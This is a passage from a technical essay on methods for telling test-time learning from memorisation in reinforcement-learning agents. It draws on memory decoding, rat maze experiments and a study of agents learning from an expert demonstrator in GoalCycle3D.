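Comparing memory readings from before and after the agent could have known the fact is important for telling learning from memorisation. An agent that learns the goal's position during the episode cannot have it in memory before finding the goal or seeing a clue to it. If the decoder locates the goal correctly at the first step of an unfamiliar maze, the position was predictable without exploration, perhaps from a visible cue or because the generator often places the goal there.

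The decoder's accuracy may rise slightly before the agent finds the goal, because searching rules places out. In an 8 × 8 room with the goal equally likely to be anywhere, a guess is right 1 time in 64 at the start. After the agent has searched 32 cells without success, a guess among the remaining cells is right 1 time in 32. A decoder that is right 30% of the time at that point must be getting information from something other than the search. Decoded maps of walls also need a baseline, because when about 30% of cells are obstacles, a decoder that calls every cell open is right about 70% of the time without reading the memory.

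Wang and colleagues fitted linear decoders on 64 dark-room tasks and tested them on 256 others. The decoders recovered the key's row and column well from the summary at step 257, but the door's less well. Perhaps the agent had not yet reached the door in some tasks, since it has to find the key first. Decoding the summary just before and just after the agent found each object would test this and show whether the information appeared when it should.

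*From Memories to Maps* trains a small transformer to choose the best next move from a record of another agent's exploration, and tracks how a map forms in the network as the record grows. In one set of tasks the world is always a 5 × 5 grid, but the goal moves and every square looks different from one task to the next. After one step of recorded experience, the network's internal representations of the squares show no spatial order. After 250 steps, neighbouring squares have similar representations, laid out much like the grid. Removing the rewards from the record has little effect on this layout, so the network can build it without information about where the goal is.

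The network also does more than repeat the paths it has been shown. When its record contained only a roundabout path to the goal, it took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a policy acting by chance.

The agent nevertheless learnt the shape of the world in training. All the tasks share the same grid, and the network represents each square in much the same way across tasks, even though the square looks different in each. During an episode, the agent learns which view belongs to which square and where the goal is, and fits both into a layout already stored in its weights. A clear map in memory is therefore not enough to show that the agent learnt the walls during the episode. To show that, the decoder would have to recover walls that differ from task to task.

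### Information the agent does not use

Memory can contain a fact that has no effect on behaviour. A transformer's context includes everything the agent has observed, so a powerful enough decoder could work out the maze from it even if the agent ignored it. A decoder can also calculate the agent's position from a recurrent network that counts moves. Simple decoders and comparisons with an untrained network reduce this problem, but only an intervention can show what the agent uses.

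*Embodied World Models Emerge* turned each path into an image and found ten separate patterns in the agent's memory that matched patterns in the images, with correlations above 0.8. An agent that remembered only where it had just walked could also produce a good match, so the paper's experiment randomising parts of the memory is stronger evidence than the correlations.

*From Memories to Maps* concludes that its network chose moves in grid tasks by working out the direction of the goal, rather than by comparing the values of squares, meaning the future reward the agent could expect from each. A decoder could accurately predict these values, but its predictions were better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal than when they used the moves actually available. They infer that the network stores positions, from which value can be calculated. Blocking access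 to memories of places near the agent or near the goal in the network's second layer made its decisions worse, as this explanation predicts. Blocking memories of the places in between did not, so the network was apparently not planning its path step by step when it made the decision.

In another set of tasks, the same kind of network had to find a reward in a branching maze with 127 places. The best move from almost everywhere is back towards the root. The agent must choose a branch in only six places, on the path from the root to the reward. An agent that always went back would be correct in about 95% of places, so an average over all of them would make it look excellent even if it knew nothing about the goal. The experiments therefore concentrated on those six places.

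There the network appeared to mark the memories on the path to the reward and to look up the marks when it needed to choose. When its last layer could attend only to memories of its current place, it made the same choice as long as some of those memories were marked, but chose worse when none were. The network had done the calculation earlier and stored the result alongside the original experience.

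Once a transformer has processed its record, information about the goal may have spread to entries for other places. Deleting the entry that records the agent finding the reward may therefore leave the goal's position stored in other entries. The tester should instead edit the original record and have the network process it again from the beginning.

Wang and colleagues tested the use of memory more directly by leaving the summary in place but preventing the agent from attending to it when choosing actions. In the dark room, the agent's performance fell to that of the version trained without long-term memory. Blocking the earlier steps in its short-term record hurt performance about as much, so the agent depended on both. Bhoopchand and colleagues found single neurons that track a demonstrator in their imitation agent, but a similar test is needed to show whether the agent relies on that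 information.

### Cluster plots as evidence against memorisation

Researchers often plot an agent's memory by reducing each memory state to a point in two dimensions and colouring the points by task. Separate clusters for each task do not show that the agent has understood how the tasks differ. An agent that relies on task recognition should also produce clusters, probably very tidy ones, since it only needs a separate label for each training task. Even an untrained recurrent network can produce them if the tasks look different, because different observations lead to different activations.

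A two-dimensional plot can also miss information that the memory contains. In the dark room, Wang and colleagues' plots arranged the tasks by key position most clearly for one of their three trained agents, but their decoders recovered that position about equally well from all three.

Clusters in the memory of an agent like Najar and colleagues' would show that it can tell tasks apart, which both recognition and learning require. Their agent's success rate of over 50% on robot-arm tasks from families kept out of training is better evidence against stored solutions, although the new families may still share movements with the old ones. They also show the agent's paths on its first, second, fifth and tenth attempts at one maze with a hidden reward. It explores new areas and repeats itself less on later attempts, as it would if it remembered where it had searched.

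Deleting the summaries of earlier attempts would test that interpretation. If the agent then went back to areas it had already searched, the summaries had been guiding its exploration. If it continued into new areas, the pattern would have another cause, such as chance or a search order stored in the weights. Replacing the summaries with those from a maze where the agent had searched different areas would be a stronger test, because an agent guided by them should avoid places it had not yet visited in the current maze.

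## Moving the goal, the start or the walls

Memorisation and test-time learning predict different paths when the tester changes one thing about a maze that an agent has mastered, such as the position of the goal. The tester makes the change between two attempts, keeping the weights frozen and carrying over the memory state. The tester also has to check the training set for near-duplicates of the changed maze.

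Psychologists have run tests like this on rats since the 1930s. A rat learns a maze by running through it, so its practice runs correspond to an agent's attempts within an episode rather than to the agent's training. Rats also learn from the test itself, so experimenters can surprise each animal only a few times. With an agent, the tester can save the memory state just before the change and restore it for every test, so the agent has no memory of earlier tests.

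### A new start

A plus-maze has four arms that meet at a crossing. Suppose a rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm. It may have learnt to turn right at the crossing, or it may have learnt where the food is. To find out which, the experimenter releases it from the south arm. A rat that turns right again ends up in the east arm, and researchers call it a response learner. A rat that turns left, back to the west arm, is a place learner.

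Goodman's *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021) traces the history of the test. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats on two separate tasks. One rewarded them for always making the same turn and the other for always going to the same place, and the rats learnt the place task much faster. Blodgett and McCutchan later designed a maze that a rat could solve either way, in a room that was uniform except for a single reflective disc, and most of their rats repeated the turn. In later experiments, rats tended to return to the same place in rooms with many landmarks and to repeat the same turn in rooms with few.

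The amount of practice also affects the result. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, gave rats four runs a day from the same start and released them from the opposite arm on days 8 and 16. Untreated rats went to the food's usual location on day 8 but repeated their practised turn on day 16. Rats given an injection that temporarily silenced the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits, went to the food's location on both days. Extra practice had therefore not erased the rats' knowledge of the location, although their behaviour no longer showed it. An agent that repeats its turn may likewise still have the goal's position in memory, so the test is worth running after a few attempts and again after many.

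The maze for this test needs landmarks that stay the same from task to task while the goal moves. It needs several, because an agent can walk straight towards a single one. Plain grey walls help to stop an agent from recognising a training maze, but a grey plus-maze looks the same from the north and south arms, so an agent that sees only what is in front of it could not tell that its start had changed. *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition* describes rotating the maze by 90° after every two runs so that rats don't follow marks on the maze itself. In a simulated maze, the tester can shuffle the textures of nearby walls and leave the distant landmarks alone.

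An agent that repeats the same turn from a new start may still have learnt that turn at test time. If the goal arm varies at random between episodes and nothing marks it, the agent must have found the goal during the episode. Changing the start then tests only whether it learnt a route or something more like a map. The agents in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* returned to the same start after every success, so learning either a route or a map could explain why their paths got shorter.

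An agent that picks an arm at random will choose the correct one half the time, so a single plus-maze proves little. Over 20 mazes, it would have only about a 2% chance of choosing correctly 15 or more times.

### A moved goal

In the water maze, a rat swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. In the standard version, the platform stays in the same place for days. Steele and Morris introduced a version in which the platform moves every day. *The McGill Transgenic Rat Model of Alzheimer's Disease* describes this version as a test of one-trial spatial learning.

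*Delay-dependent impairment of spatial working memory with inhibition of NR2B-containing NMDA receptors* gives a typical procedure. The pool is 150 cm across and the platform 9 cm, so it takes up less than 0.4% of the surface. Each rat makes four attempts a day, from starting points that vary, with a limit of 90 seconds. On the first attempt it cannot know where the platform is. By the second, it has had one chance to learn. The average saving over $D$ days is

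$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\big(L_{d,1} - L_{d,2}\big),$$

where $L_{d,k}$ is the time taken on attempt $k$ of day $d$. When the second attempt begins somewhere else, repeating the first path does not help. Researchers can also lengthen the wait between the two attempts to find out how long the memory lasts.

In this procedure, if a rat has not found the platform after 90 seconds, the experimenter guides it there and lets it stay for 30 seconds, so every rat has the same chance to learn the position before its second attempt. An agent that fails its first attempt usually learns only where the goal is not, so a poor second attempt may reflect bad luck in the first search. Moving the agent to the goal for a few steps after a failure would remove this disadvantage.

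In Mirowski and colleagues' I-shaped maze, the goal is in one of four alcoves. An efficient searcher visits 2.5 alcoves on average to find the goal, and an agent that remembers the position visits one on its next attempt. If the tester then moves the goal to one of the other three alcoves, the agent that remembers checks the old alcove first and then searches the others, which takes three visits on average. On the following attempt it needs one again. An agent with no memory averages 2.5 visits on every attempt, and an agent with a fixed route to the old alcove never finds the goal. A tester who measured only the first attempt after the move would therefore rank the agent that remembers below the agent with no memory.

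If the goal appeared in each of the four alcoves during training, the agent may be choosing among stored routes, so some goal positions in the test should be new.

The tester can also leave the goal where it is and take away its reward. Goodman describes an equivalent test for rats, in which experimenters pair the food with an injection that causes illness. Rats that had learnt where the food was then tended to stop going there, while rats that had learnt which way to turn often continued. An agent that keeps returning to an unrewarded goal is probably following a stored route, if there is a reward elsewhere in the maze.

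Moving the goal tests memory only if the goal is hidden from the agent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every episode takes place in a new 8 × 8 maze, and the goal is an object of fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross, that appears in the image the agent receives. An agent can walk to the cross wherever it is without remembering anything. This design suits a study of which features an agent treats as its goal.

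A study can also resemble the water maze without testing learning within an episode. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a simulated square pool 300 units wide, with an invisible platform 20 units wide. The agents started at random positions, but the platform stayed in the same corner throughout training and testing, so the weights could hold its position. Liu and Borisyuk trained an image classifier to sort the agents' paths into five types:

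| Type | Path |
|---|---|
| Direct | Straight to the platform with few detours |
| Indirect | To the platform after a few detours |
| Corner test | To a nearby corner as a guess, then to the platform |
| Circling | Round the pool at a set distance from the walls |
| Stuck | Hardly any movement |

The classifier was about 80% accurate, and over 90% accurate when it only had to separate the first three types from the last two. In the harder pools, agents often circled early in training and later switched to direct paths and corner tests, much as rats move from searching to more efficient strategies. But rats improve by learning in the pool, whereas the agents improved because training changed their weights.

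The study also shows that a single direct path does not prove an agent knew where the platform was. In one pool, the wall colours made two opposite corners look identical, so the best an agent could do was try one and then the other. The first guess was right half the time, and the classifier then labelled the path direct. Distinguishing a knowledgeable agent from a lucky one would require further attempts with the platform in new places.

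### A blocked corridor

Tolman and Honzik's detour test used a maze with three paths from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest, and paths 1 and 2 shared their final stretch. In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (2011), Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 simulated rats. On the first day, each rat made one forced run along each path and nine free runs. On each of the next 13 days, it made ten runs with path 1 blocked before the shared stretch and two with no block. When path 1 was blocked, path 2 was the best detour, and the rats preferred it.

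For the last seven runs, the researchers moved the block to the shared stretch, which closed path 2 as well. A rat that had learnt the habit of taking path 2 whenever path 1 was closed would run into the same block again, whereas one that knew how the paths joined would go straight to path 3. The simulated rats chose path 3 significantly more often than path 2, as Tolman and Honzik had reported for real ones. The first of the seven runs is the most informative, because after that an animal may have learnt by trial and error that path 2 is closed.

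Martinet and colleagues' simulated rats learnt by changing the connections in their networks, not with frozen weights, but they show that an agent can fail a detour test even after learning the layout. In a maze four times as large, simulated rats without the part of the model that summarises whole corridors no longer preferred the correct detour. The signal that their planning relied on faded before it had spread back from the goal to the junction. A tester whose agent fails in a large maze should therefore try a small one too.

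After blocking an agent's usual path, a tester can tell what the agent has learnt from the number of steps it takes on the next two attempts. Suppose the best path takes 12 steps, the next-best takes 18, and the agent discovers the block after five. An agent that knows both paths walks five steps, returns to the start and takes the detour, which makes 28 steps in total. On the second attempt it takes 18 steps if it remembers the block and 28 if it has forgotten it. An agent that had learnt only its original route has to search, which might take 60 steps, but it should still be faster the next time. A fixed-route agent stays at the block on every attempt.

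An agent that relies on task recognition may follow the route from another training maze when its path is blocked. If that route gets around the block, researchers can tell whether the agent found the detour by learning during the test only by placing a block somewhere else.

The agent must not be able to see the block in advance. *HRM-Agent* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent reasoning model in mazes with doors or changing obstacles. Every observation included the walls, the doors and the location of the goal, so an agent can get round a closed door by planning from the current observation, without remembering earlier attempts. Success in these mazes is evidence of planning. To test learning, the designers would have to hide the state of each door until the agent was next to it.

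### An opened shortcut

In another experiment from 1946, Tolman and colleagues trained rats on a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. Many rats took one that pointed roughly towards the food. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* warns that textbooks omit the follow-up research, so readers can easily take this result as final. In one later experiment without visual cues, rats again favoured paths on the right, the side where the food was. The preference disappeared when the training path had equal numbers of left and right turns and ended with a left turn. A test for agents should balance the turns in the same way, or researchers could mistake a habit of turning right for a sense of direction.

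According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Banino and others trained a recurrent network in 2018 to track an artificial agent's position from its movements. The network developed patterns of activity resembling those of grid cells, which help animals measure distance and direction. These patterns improved the agent's navigation and helped it take shortcuts as mammals do. Such an agent may have learned to measure distance and direction entirely in training, leaving only the goal's position to learn during the episode.

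Failure to take a shortcut is weak evidence that an agent cannot learn. The old path still works, and for all the agent knows, the new opening may be a dead end. Suppose the opening is equally likely to save six steps on every attempt or to waste ten steps once. Trying it saves steps on average if at least two attempts remain, but not on the last one, so an agent may be right to ignore it. Tolman and Honzik's forced runs suggest a fairer test. To force the agent through the shortcut, the tester closes the old path for one attempt and then reopens it. An agent that learns should choose the shortcut from then on.

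### Replaying the actions alone

A simple baseline shows how much of an agent's success depends on its observations. The tester records the agent's actions on its best attempt before the change, then replays them in the changed maze without using observations. In a deterministic world, the replay reaches the goal whenever the start is the same and the change leaves the recorded path open.

Suppose the tester blocks a random opening in each of many mazes, and the block falls on the agent's route in only 30% of them. Replaying the original actions still succeeds in the other 70%. An agent that succeeds in 75% does only five percentage points better than the replay, even though its score looks high. Counting only the mazes where the replay fails gives a much clearer result.

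In Liu and Borisyuk's pool, everything after the random start is deterministic, so a replay from the same position and heading would always find the platform. If the heading differed by 0.2 radians, the size of a single turn, a replay of 20 forward moves of 10 units each would end about 40 units off target. The platform is 20 units wide, so the replay would normally miss it. A small change to the starting heading can therefore expose a memorised list of actions, as Raparthy and colleagues' random repeats do.

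The recording also shows when the agent responds to the change. If the agent met a blocked corridor at step 5, its actions should match the recording up to that point and differ afterwards. If they differ from the first step, something other than the block has affected the agent. Many agents choose partly at random, so the tester should use the same random numbers in both runs or compare the policy's probabilities for each action.

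### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the agent was reaching the goal reliably before the change:

| Change | Fixed route | Task recognition | Test-time learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start | Repeats the same moves and ends in the wrong place | Direct if it has a stored route from there | Direct if it learnt a map; otherwise a search for a familiar stretch |
| Moved goal | Goes to the old place on every attempt | Goes to the old place, then to other goal positions from training | Goes to the old place, searches once, then goes direct |
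| Blocked corridor | Stops at the block on every attempt | Switches to the route of another training maze | Takes a detour at once or after one search, then avoids the block |
| Opened shortcut | Keeps to the old path | Keeps to the old path unless a training maze had the same opening | May keep to the old path, but uses the shortcut after trying it once |

Recovery time is the number of attempts an agent needs before its path is close to the shortest one in the changed maze. The comparison has to be with the new shortest path, because even the best detour may be longer than the old route. The number of attempts the agent needed to learn the original maze is a reasonable guide to how many recovery should take. If it needed four then and ten now, its old memories may be slowing it down. Wiping its memory when the maze changes would test this.

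An agent that recovers only in easy mazes can have a misleadingly short average recovery time. *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026) shows a similar problem with path lengths. It compares two versions of an agent in random mazes, one of which has a short-term memory modelled on astrocytes, a type of brain cell that supports neurons. In mazes with fixed obstacles, the version without this memory completed only 13.0% to 45.9% of routes, depending on the density of walls. These were mostly easier routes, such as those with the goal close to the start, so its typical path was misleadingly short. The researchers therefore also computed the other version's path length using only the mazes that both had completed. The same correction works for recovery times, as long as the tester reports failures separately. The study also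 includes mazes whose obstacles move while the agent is navigating, but a tester who wants to measure recovery should make one change and then keep the maze fixed.

### Changes the agent never met in training

An agent may fail these tests because its training never included such changes. If every goal stayed in place for a whole episode, the agent had no reason to learn that a goal can move. It may learn new mazes well and still keep returning to the alcove where the goal used to be. Run and Ding's warning about blaming failures on a lack of capacity applies here.

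*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* examines how exposure to a shortcut during training affects whether agents use it. The agents had to reach an invisible goal at the end of a corridor divided in the middle by a pink wall. In a fixed share of training episodes, the wall was open and provided a shortcut. The researchers then tested frozen copies of each agent from the same 50 starts with the wall open and with it closed. All the agents soon found near-optimal paths when it was closed. When it was open, agents that had met the shortcut in 10% of training episodes used it about half the time, while those that had met it in 30% or more used it nearly every time.

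All the agents had the same type of network and memory, so the difference came from training. A tester who saw only the 10% agents might have concluded that their design could not handle shortcuts. The researchers suspect that even these agents would have reached the best policy with longer training. They also propose showing people a few shortcuts before the equivalent human test, which they expect would make habitual route followers much more likely to take shortcuts.

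The remedy is to train a second agent of the same design on mazes that change during the episode, and give both agents the same test. If only the second recovers, the design can handle such changes, but the first agent's training did not teach it to. If neither recovers, the cause may be the design, the size of the memory or too little training.

An agent trained on changes can still memorise them. In the shortcut experiment, the goal and the pink wall never moved, so an agent only had to recognise which of two familiar mazes it was in. The second agent should therefore practise the type of change used in the test, but not the particular change. Animal researchers often do this. In Tolman and Honzik's design, each rat makes 130 runs with a block before the block appears somewhere new, and rats in the water-maze procedure practise with a moving platform for three days before the test.

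The tester also needs changes that leave the best path unchanged, such as a wall across the entrance to a dead end that the agent passes on its way. The comparison is only useful if the agent can see the change. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of unchanged mazes, 60% of mazes with a harmless new wall, and 50% of mazes where the wall blocks its route. Then 30 points of the 40-point drop come from the unfamiliar sight of a new wall, and 10 come from the need to find another route.

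Opening the pink wall both creates a shortcut and removes the most prominent landmark in the maze. Painting the closed wall white would remove the landmark without opening the shortcut. If the agent then got lost, the missing landmark could explain why it failed to use the open shortcut, and the tester would need to repeat the experiment with a landmark that stays in place.

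## Testing with a demonstrator the agent has never met

In the tests so far, the agent had to find out about its task by exploring. A tester can instead add a co-player that already knows the solution, remove it partway through the episode, and see what the agent can still do. This lets the tester control what information the agent receives and when. But if the agent follows the co-player to the goal, that alone doesn't show whether it needed the help or already knew the way.

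Bhoopchand and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in detail. They use "cultural transmission" to mean one agent passing information to another in real time. They released the study as a preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, in 2022 and published a revised version in *Nature Communications* in 2023.

### A hidden order of spheres

The environment, GoalCycle3D, is a simulated 3D landscape with several coloured spheres. An agent earns reward by entering the spheres in a particular cyclic order, such as red, blue, green, yellow and back to red, and earns just as much for the reverse order. At the start of each episode, the environment picks the order and the spheres' positions at random. The agent senses the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction, and the colour of any sphere, but not the order.

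The first sphere always earns 1 point, and so does each later sphere that the agent enters in the correct order. A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the agent then continues as if that sphere were its first. With $n$ spheres there are $(n-1)!$ cyclic orders, two of which earn reward, so the chance of guessing a correct one is

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}.$$

With five spheres, two of the four that remain after the first are correct, then one of three, then one of two, so the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. The chance is 1/3 with four spheres and 1/60 with six. An agent that wanders at random among five spheres also loses about one point for every five spheres it enters.

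The expert is a scripted bot with access to the correct order of the spheres. An agent can learn the order by watching the expert or by trying spheres and seeing which earn reward. The agent cannot rely on a fixed route, because the correct route through the same arrangement of spheres differs between episodes. The tasks are therefore mutually exclusive in Yin and colleagues' sense.

The chance of 1/12 applies only if the arrangement of the spheres gives no hint about the order, which was not quite true in training. Bhoopchand and colleagues sampled their training games so that routes with different numbers of self-crossings were equally common. A route shaped like a five-pointed star crosses itself five times and is possible only when the spheres form a pentagon. If the spheres' positions and the order were both random, the star would be the rewarded route in about 3% of games, but this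 sampling raises its share to 20%. By a rough calculation, an agent that saw a pentagon and tried the star first could be right about half the time. Testing the agent alone would reveal this kind of advantage.

### An expert that comes and goes

If the expert were always present in training, the agent could earn full reward by following it and would have no reason to remember the order. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore used expert dropout. At every step of training, the expert had a small probability of disappearing or, if it was already hidden, of coming back. In the main training run this probability varied, giving between 2 and 40 switches on average in an episode of 1,800 steps. An agent that remembered the order could keep earning reward while the expert was hidden. In most of the tests, the expert left once, halfway through the episode.

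The researchers also trained the network to predict the expert co-player's position from its memory state. They call this an attention loss because it encourages the network to keep track of the expert. It applies only during training, so the agent does not receive the expert's exact position in the test.

Training varied the tasks through automatic domain randomisation, which draws each setting from a range that starts narrow and widens as the agent improves. Seven settings varied: the size of the world, the density of two kinds of obstacle, the height and spacing of the bumps in the ground, the expert's speed, and the probability that the expert appears or disappears. The training program regularly fixed one setting at the edge of its range and measured how much the agent gained from the expert. It widened the range if the gain was above an upper threshold and narrowed it if the gain was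 below a lower one. This kept the tasks easy enough for the agent to follow the expert but too hard for it to manage alone.

One reason Bhoopchand and colleagues give for this variety is that, without it, an agent can memorise the best route and ignore the expert. Following a memorised route could then be mistaken for transmission.

### The cultural transmission score

The researchers tested the agent three times in each task: with the expert present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), with the expert present for only the first half ($A_{\text{half}}$), and without the expert ($A_{\text{solo}}$). If $E$ is the expert's own reward over a whole episode, the cultural transmission score is

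$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}\right) - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

The score is the difference between the agent's average reward in the two runs with an expert and its reward when alone, divided by the expert's reward, $E$. Dividing by $E$ makes large and small worlds comparable, since even a perfect player has time to reach fewer spheres when they are farther apart.

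Suppose the expert earns 24 points. An agent that follows it perfectly but remembers nothing earns 24 with the expert present throughout, 12 when it leaves halfway, and 0 alone. Its average with an expert is 18, so its score is (18 − 0)/24 = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the order perfectly earns 24 even when the expert leaves, which gives a score of 1. An agent that does equally well in all three conditions scores 0, however well that is:

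| Agent | Expert throughout | Expert for half | No expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enters a sphere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows but forgets | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 24 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows a correct stored route | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Finds the order by its own experiments | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Experiments when alone, copies an expert when there is one | 24 | 24 | 20 | 0.17 |
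| Follows a correct stored route only when an expert appears | 24 | 24 | 0 | 1 |

A score near 0 doesn't show whether an agent has memorised the task or learns it without help, because in both cases the agent does as well alone as with the expert. An agent that uses the expert whenever it can but manages well alone also scores low.

The reward from the solo runs separates some of these cases. An agent that never enters a sphere earns nothing. One that experiments makes mistakes only at the start of the episode, while one with a correct stored route makes none. In 60 new games with five spheres, luck alone would produce about five mistake-free first laps, so an agent that manages 50 must have had information about the order before the episode began. The tester should therefore report all three rewards beside the score and plot the solo reward over time.

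Scores between the landmarks are also ambiguous, as noted in the preprint. An agent that earns 80% of the expert's reward while following and 60% after the expert leaves scores 0.75, the same as the perfect follower that remembers nothing, even though this agent remembers much of what it saw.

### Why the tasks must be new

The last agent in the table shows why a high score does not rule out memorisation. It does nothing alone, but follows a route stored in its weights when a co-player appears. In a training task that route could be correct, and the agent would then get a perfect score without using anything the expert did. A more capable version could recognise the task from the expert's first few moves and then follow the matching stored route. Neither agent could have memorised a route for a held-out task during training.

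Bhoopchand and colleagues describe their hold-out as probabilistic, because the same generator produced the training and test worlds from different random seeds. For five spheres in a flat world, they count 53,130 ways to place the spheres on a coarse grid and about 3 million combinations of placement and colours. They sampled at most 50 of these combinations for training worlds with the same settings as a test world, and 12 for the test worlds. The chance that any of the 12 matches any of the 50 is about 0.02%.

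This argument covers exact copies with identical settings, but training also included worlds with slightly different settings. The researchers report about 4 million steps an hour for more than 300 hours, which is over 660,000 episodes, enough for each of the 53,130 placements to have come up about twelve times, ignoring colours and small differences in the world. The agent may well have met arrangements much like those in the test. This matters less here than it would in a maze because the order is hidden, so even an agent that had stored every route through a familiar arrangement would still have to find out which one earns reward.

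The random order also limits what the study can show about learning. Five spheres allow only 12 routes, ignoring direction, so the agent needs about 3.6 bits of information from the expert. The agent can see the spheres unless an obstacle is in the way. Success therefore shows that the agent can learn the order in which to visit places it can see, but not that it can learn the layout of an unfamiliar maze.

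Removing the expert early would be a stricter test for a stored route. If the expert leaves after entering only two of the five spheres, the other three can come in six possible orders, so an agent that knows only what the expert showed it will complete its first lap without a mistake about one time in six. An agent that has recognised a task from training will do so nearly every time.

### Two equally good directions

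The researchers used a test from animal psychology to check whether the agent follows the information the expert provides or only responds to the expert's presence. Dawson and Foss introduced the method in 1965, according to the preprint. Animals face a task with two solutions. Half watch a demonstrator use one solution, and half watch a demonstrator use the other. If the animals mostly use the solution they saw, this is evidence of imitation.

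In GoalCycle3D, an agent earns the same reward for going round the spheres in either direction. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran pairs of episodes in which the expert demonstrated opposite directions, and counted how many of the agent's complete, correct laps matched the expert's direction. Over 1,000 trials, every such lap matched. An agent that always went the same way, or picked a direction at random, would match about half the time. With no mismatches in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate of trials with a mismatch is probably below 0.3%.

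This is strong evidence that the agent uses the expert's actions. If the expert's presence had triggered one stored route, the agent would have gone the same way whichever direction the expert took. The agent also repeated a wrong route after an expert demonstrated it, which a store of correct routes would not explain.

The percentage includes only complete, correct laps, so it does not measure how often the agent succeeds. An agent that got lost in most episodes could still match the expert on 100% of the laps it finished. Laps completed while the expert is visible may match only because the agent is following the expert. The preprint reports that the agent also kept to the demonstrated direction after the expert left. A tester repeating the experiment should report laps with and without the expert separately.

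The two-option test does not replace held-out tasks. In a familiar world, an agent that has stored a route for each direction could use the expert's first move to choose between them and match the expert every time.

### Results in held-out worlds

The main held-out tests, called probe tasks, were hand-picked worlds with four or five spheres, some with obstacles and some without. The expert in these tests followed a path recorded by a human, whereas every expert in training was a scripted bot. The human took a few seconds to start and did not repeat exactly the same path on each lap, so a stored response to the bot's style of movement would not have been enough.

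Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the fully trained agent reached a transmission score of 0.85 in the empty worlds with four spheres. The best agents had trained only on games with five spheres, so the number of spheres was new, although four are easier than five. The agent scored lower in the five-sphere probe tasks.

A score of 0.85 is above the 0.75 that a perfect follower with no memory would get, but it doesn't show how much the agent remembered. If the agent followed perfectly and earned nothing in trials where it never saw the expert, it must have earned 40% of the expert's reward after the expert left. If it earned only 90% of the expert's reward while following, it must have earned 70% after the expert left to get the same score.

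The study's supplement states that all the probe tasks lay outside the training range because they were 32 metres across, larger than any training world. The published article, however, gives the empty probe worlds as 20 metres across, within the training range of 20 to 26 metres. If the article is correct, the result for empty worlds shows that the agent could cope with a new arrangement and a new expert, but not whether it could cope with an unfamiliar size.

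Bhoopchand and colleagues also varied one property of the world at a time, with the bot as the expert. The expert was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 900. They divided the agent's total reward by the expert's reward in its 900 steps, so perfect following without memory gives 1, and perfect following with perfect memory gives 2. In most variations the agent both followed and remembered, including in worlds up to about 20% beyond the training range.

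With five spheres, the agent's memory was perfect however often the route crossed itself. It also remembered well with four spheres, and with six when the route did not cross itself. In six-sphere games with many crossings, it could still follow the demonstrator perfectly but remembered less. The preprint reports that memory was also worse in larger worlds. A lap takes longer there, so the agent has to remember the start of the demonstration for more steps. The preprint suggests that longer training and a larger memory might help.

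### Remembering after the expert leaves

To test memory over a longer period, the researchers divided a 9,000-step episode into ten equal stretches, with no resets between them, and included the expert only in the first. The fully trained agent did well for several more stretches after the expert had gone, whether the demonstration came from a bot or a recorded human, even though its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent that had always had an expert during training could not continue the task once the expert had gone.

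An agent that relied on following the expert would have stopped earning reward almost immediately, so this is good evidence that the agent held the order in its memory state. But it does not measure how long the agent remembers a demonstration, because once the agent has completed a lap alone, it can remember its own lap, and the reward at each sphere confirms that it is on the right route. To measure this, a tester could hold the agent still for a while after the expert leaves, much as researchers make a rat wait between two attempts in the water maze.

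### From following to experimenting

The transmission score can also rise and fall during training. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent in a simple setting, an empty world 20 metres across with four spheres, without automatic domain randomisation. Its progress had four phases:

| Phase | What the agent did | Transmission score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learnt to move and explore, with little reward | Near 0 |
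| 2 | Followed the expert | Rose to 0.75 |
| 3 | Remembered the order when the expert was absent | Approached 1 |
| 4 | Found the order by its own experiments | Fell back towards 0 |

By the fourth phase, the agent was trying out orders, working out the correct one, and then going round the spheres faster than the expert bot. The bot always passed through the centre of each sphere, but the agent had discovered that touching the edge was enough. Its transmission score fell while its reward was still rising, so a tester who looked only at the transmission score might have concluded that the agent was losing its ability to learn.

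Memorised routes alone could not explain the fall in the score, because the correct order changed from episode to episode. If the order had stayed the same throughout training, the score would have fallen in the same way once the agent had memorised that order. The score should therefore be read alongside the solo runs in new tasks.

An agent trained without an expert never learnt to experiment. It avoided the spheres, presumably because its early guesses lost more reward than they earned. Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that imitation helped the agent trained with an expert learn to experiment. By following the expert, that agent learnt that visiting the spheres in a repeating order earned reward, and it could later search for the order on its own.

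Automatic domain randomisation kept agents out of the fourth phase. In one run where only the size of the world could grow, the training score rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7. The worlds grew as the agent improved, so it never became independent of the expert. The researchers did this to study imitation. Because training kept the agent in the main tests dependent on a demonstrator, its poor performance alone does not show what the same network could learn to do without help.

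### Which parts of the training mattered

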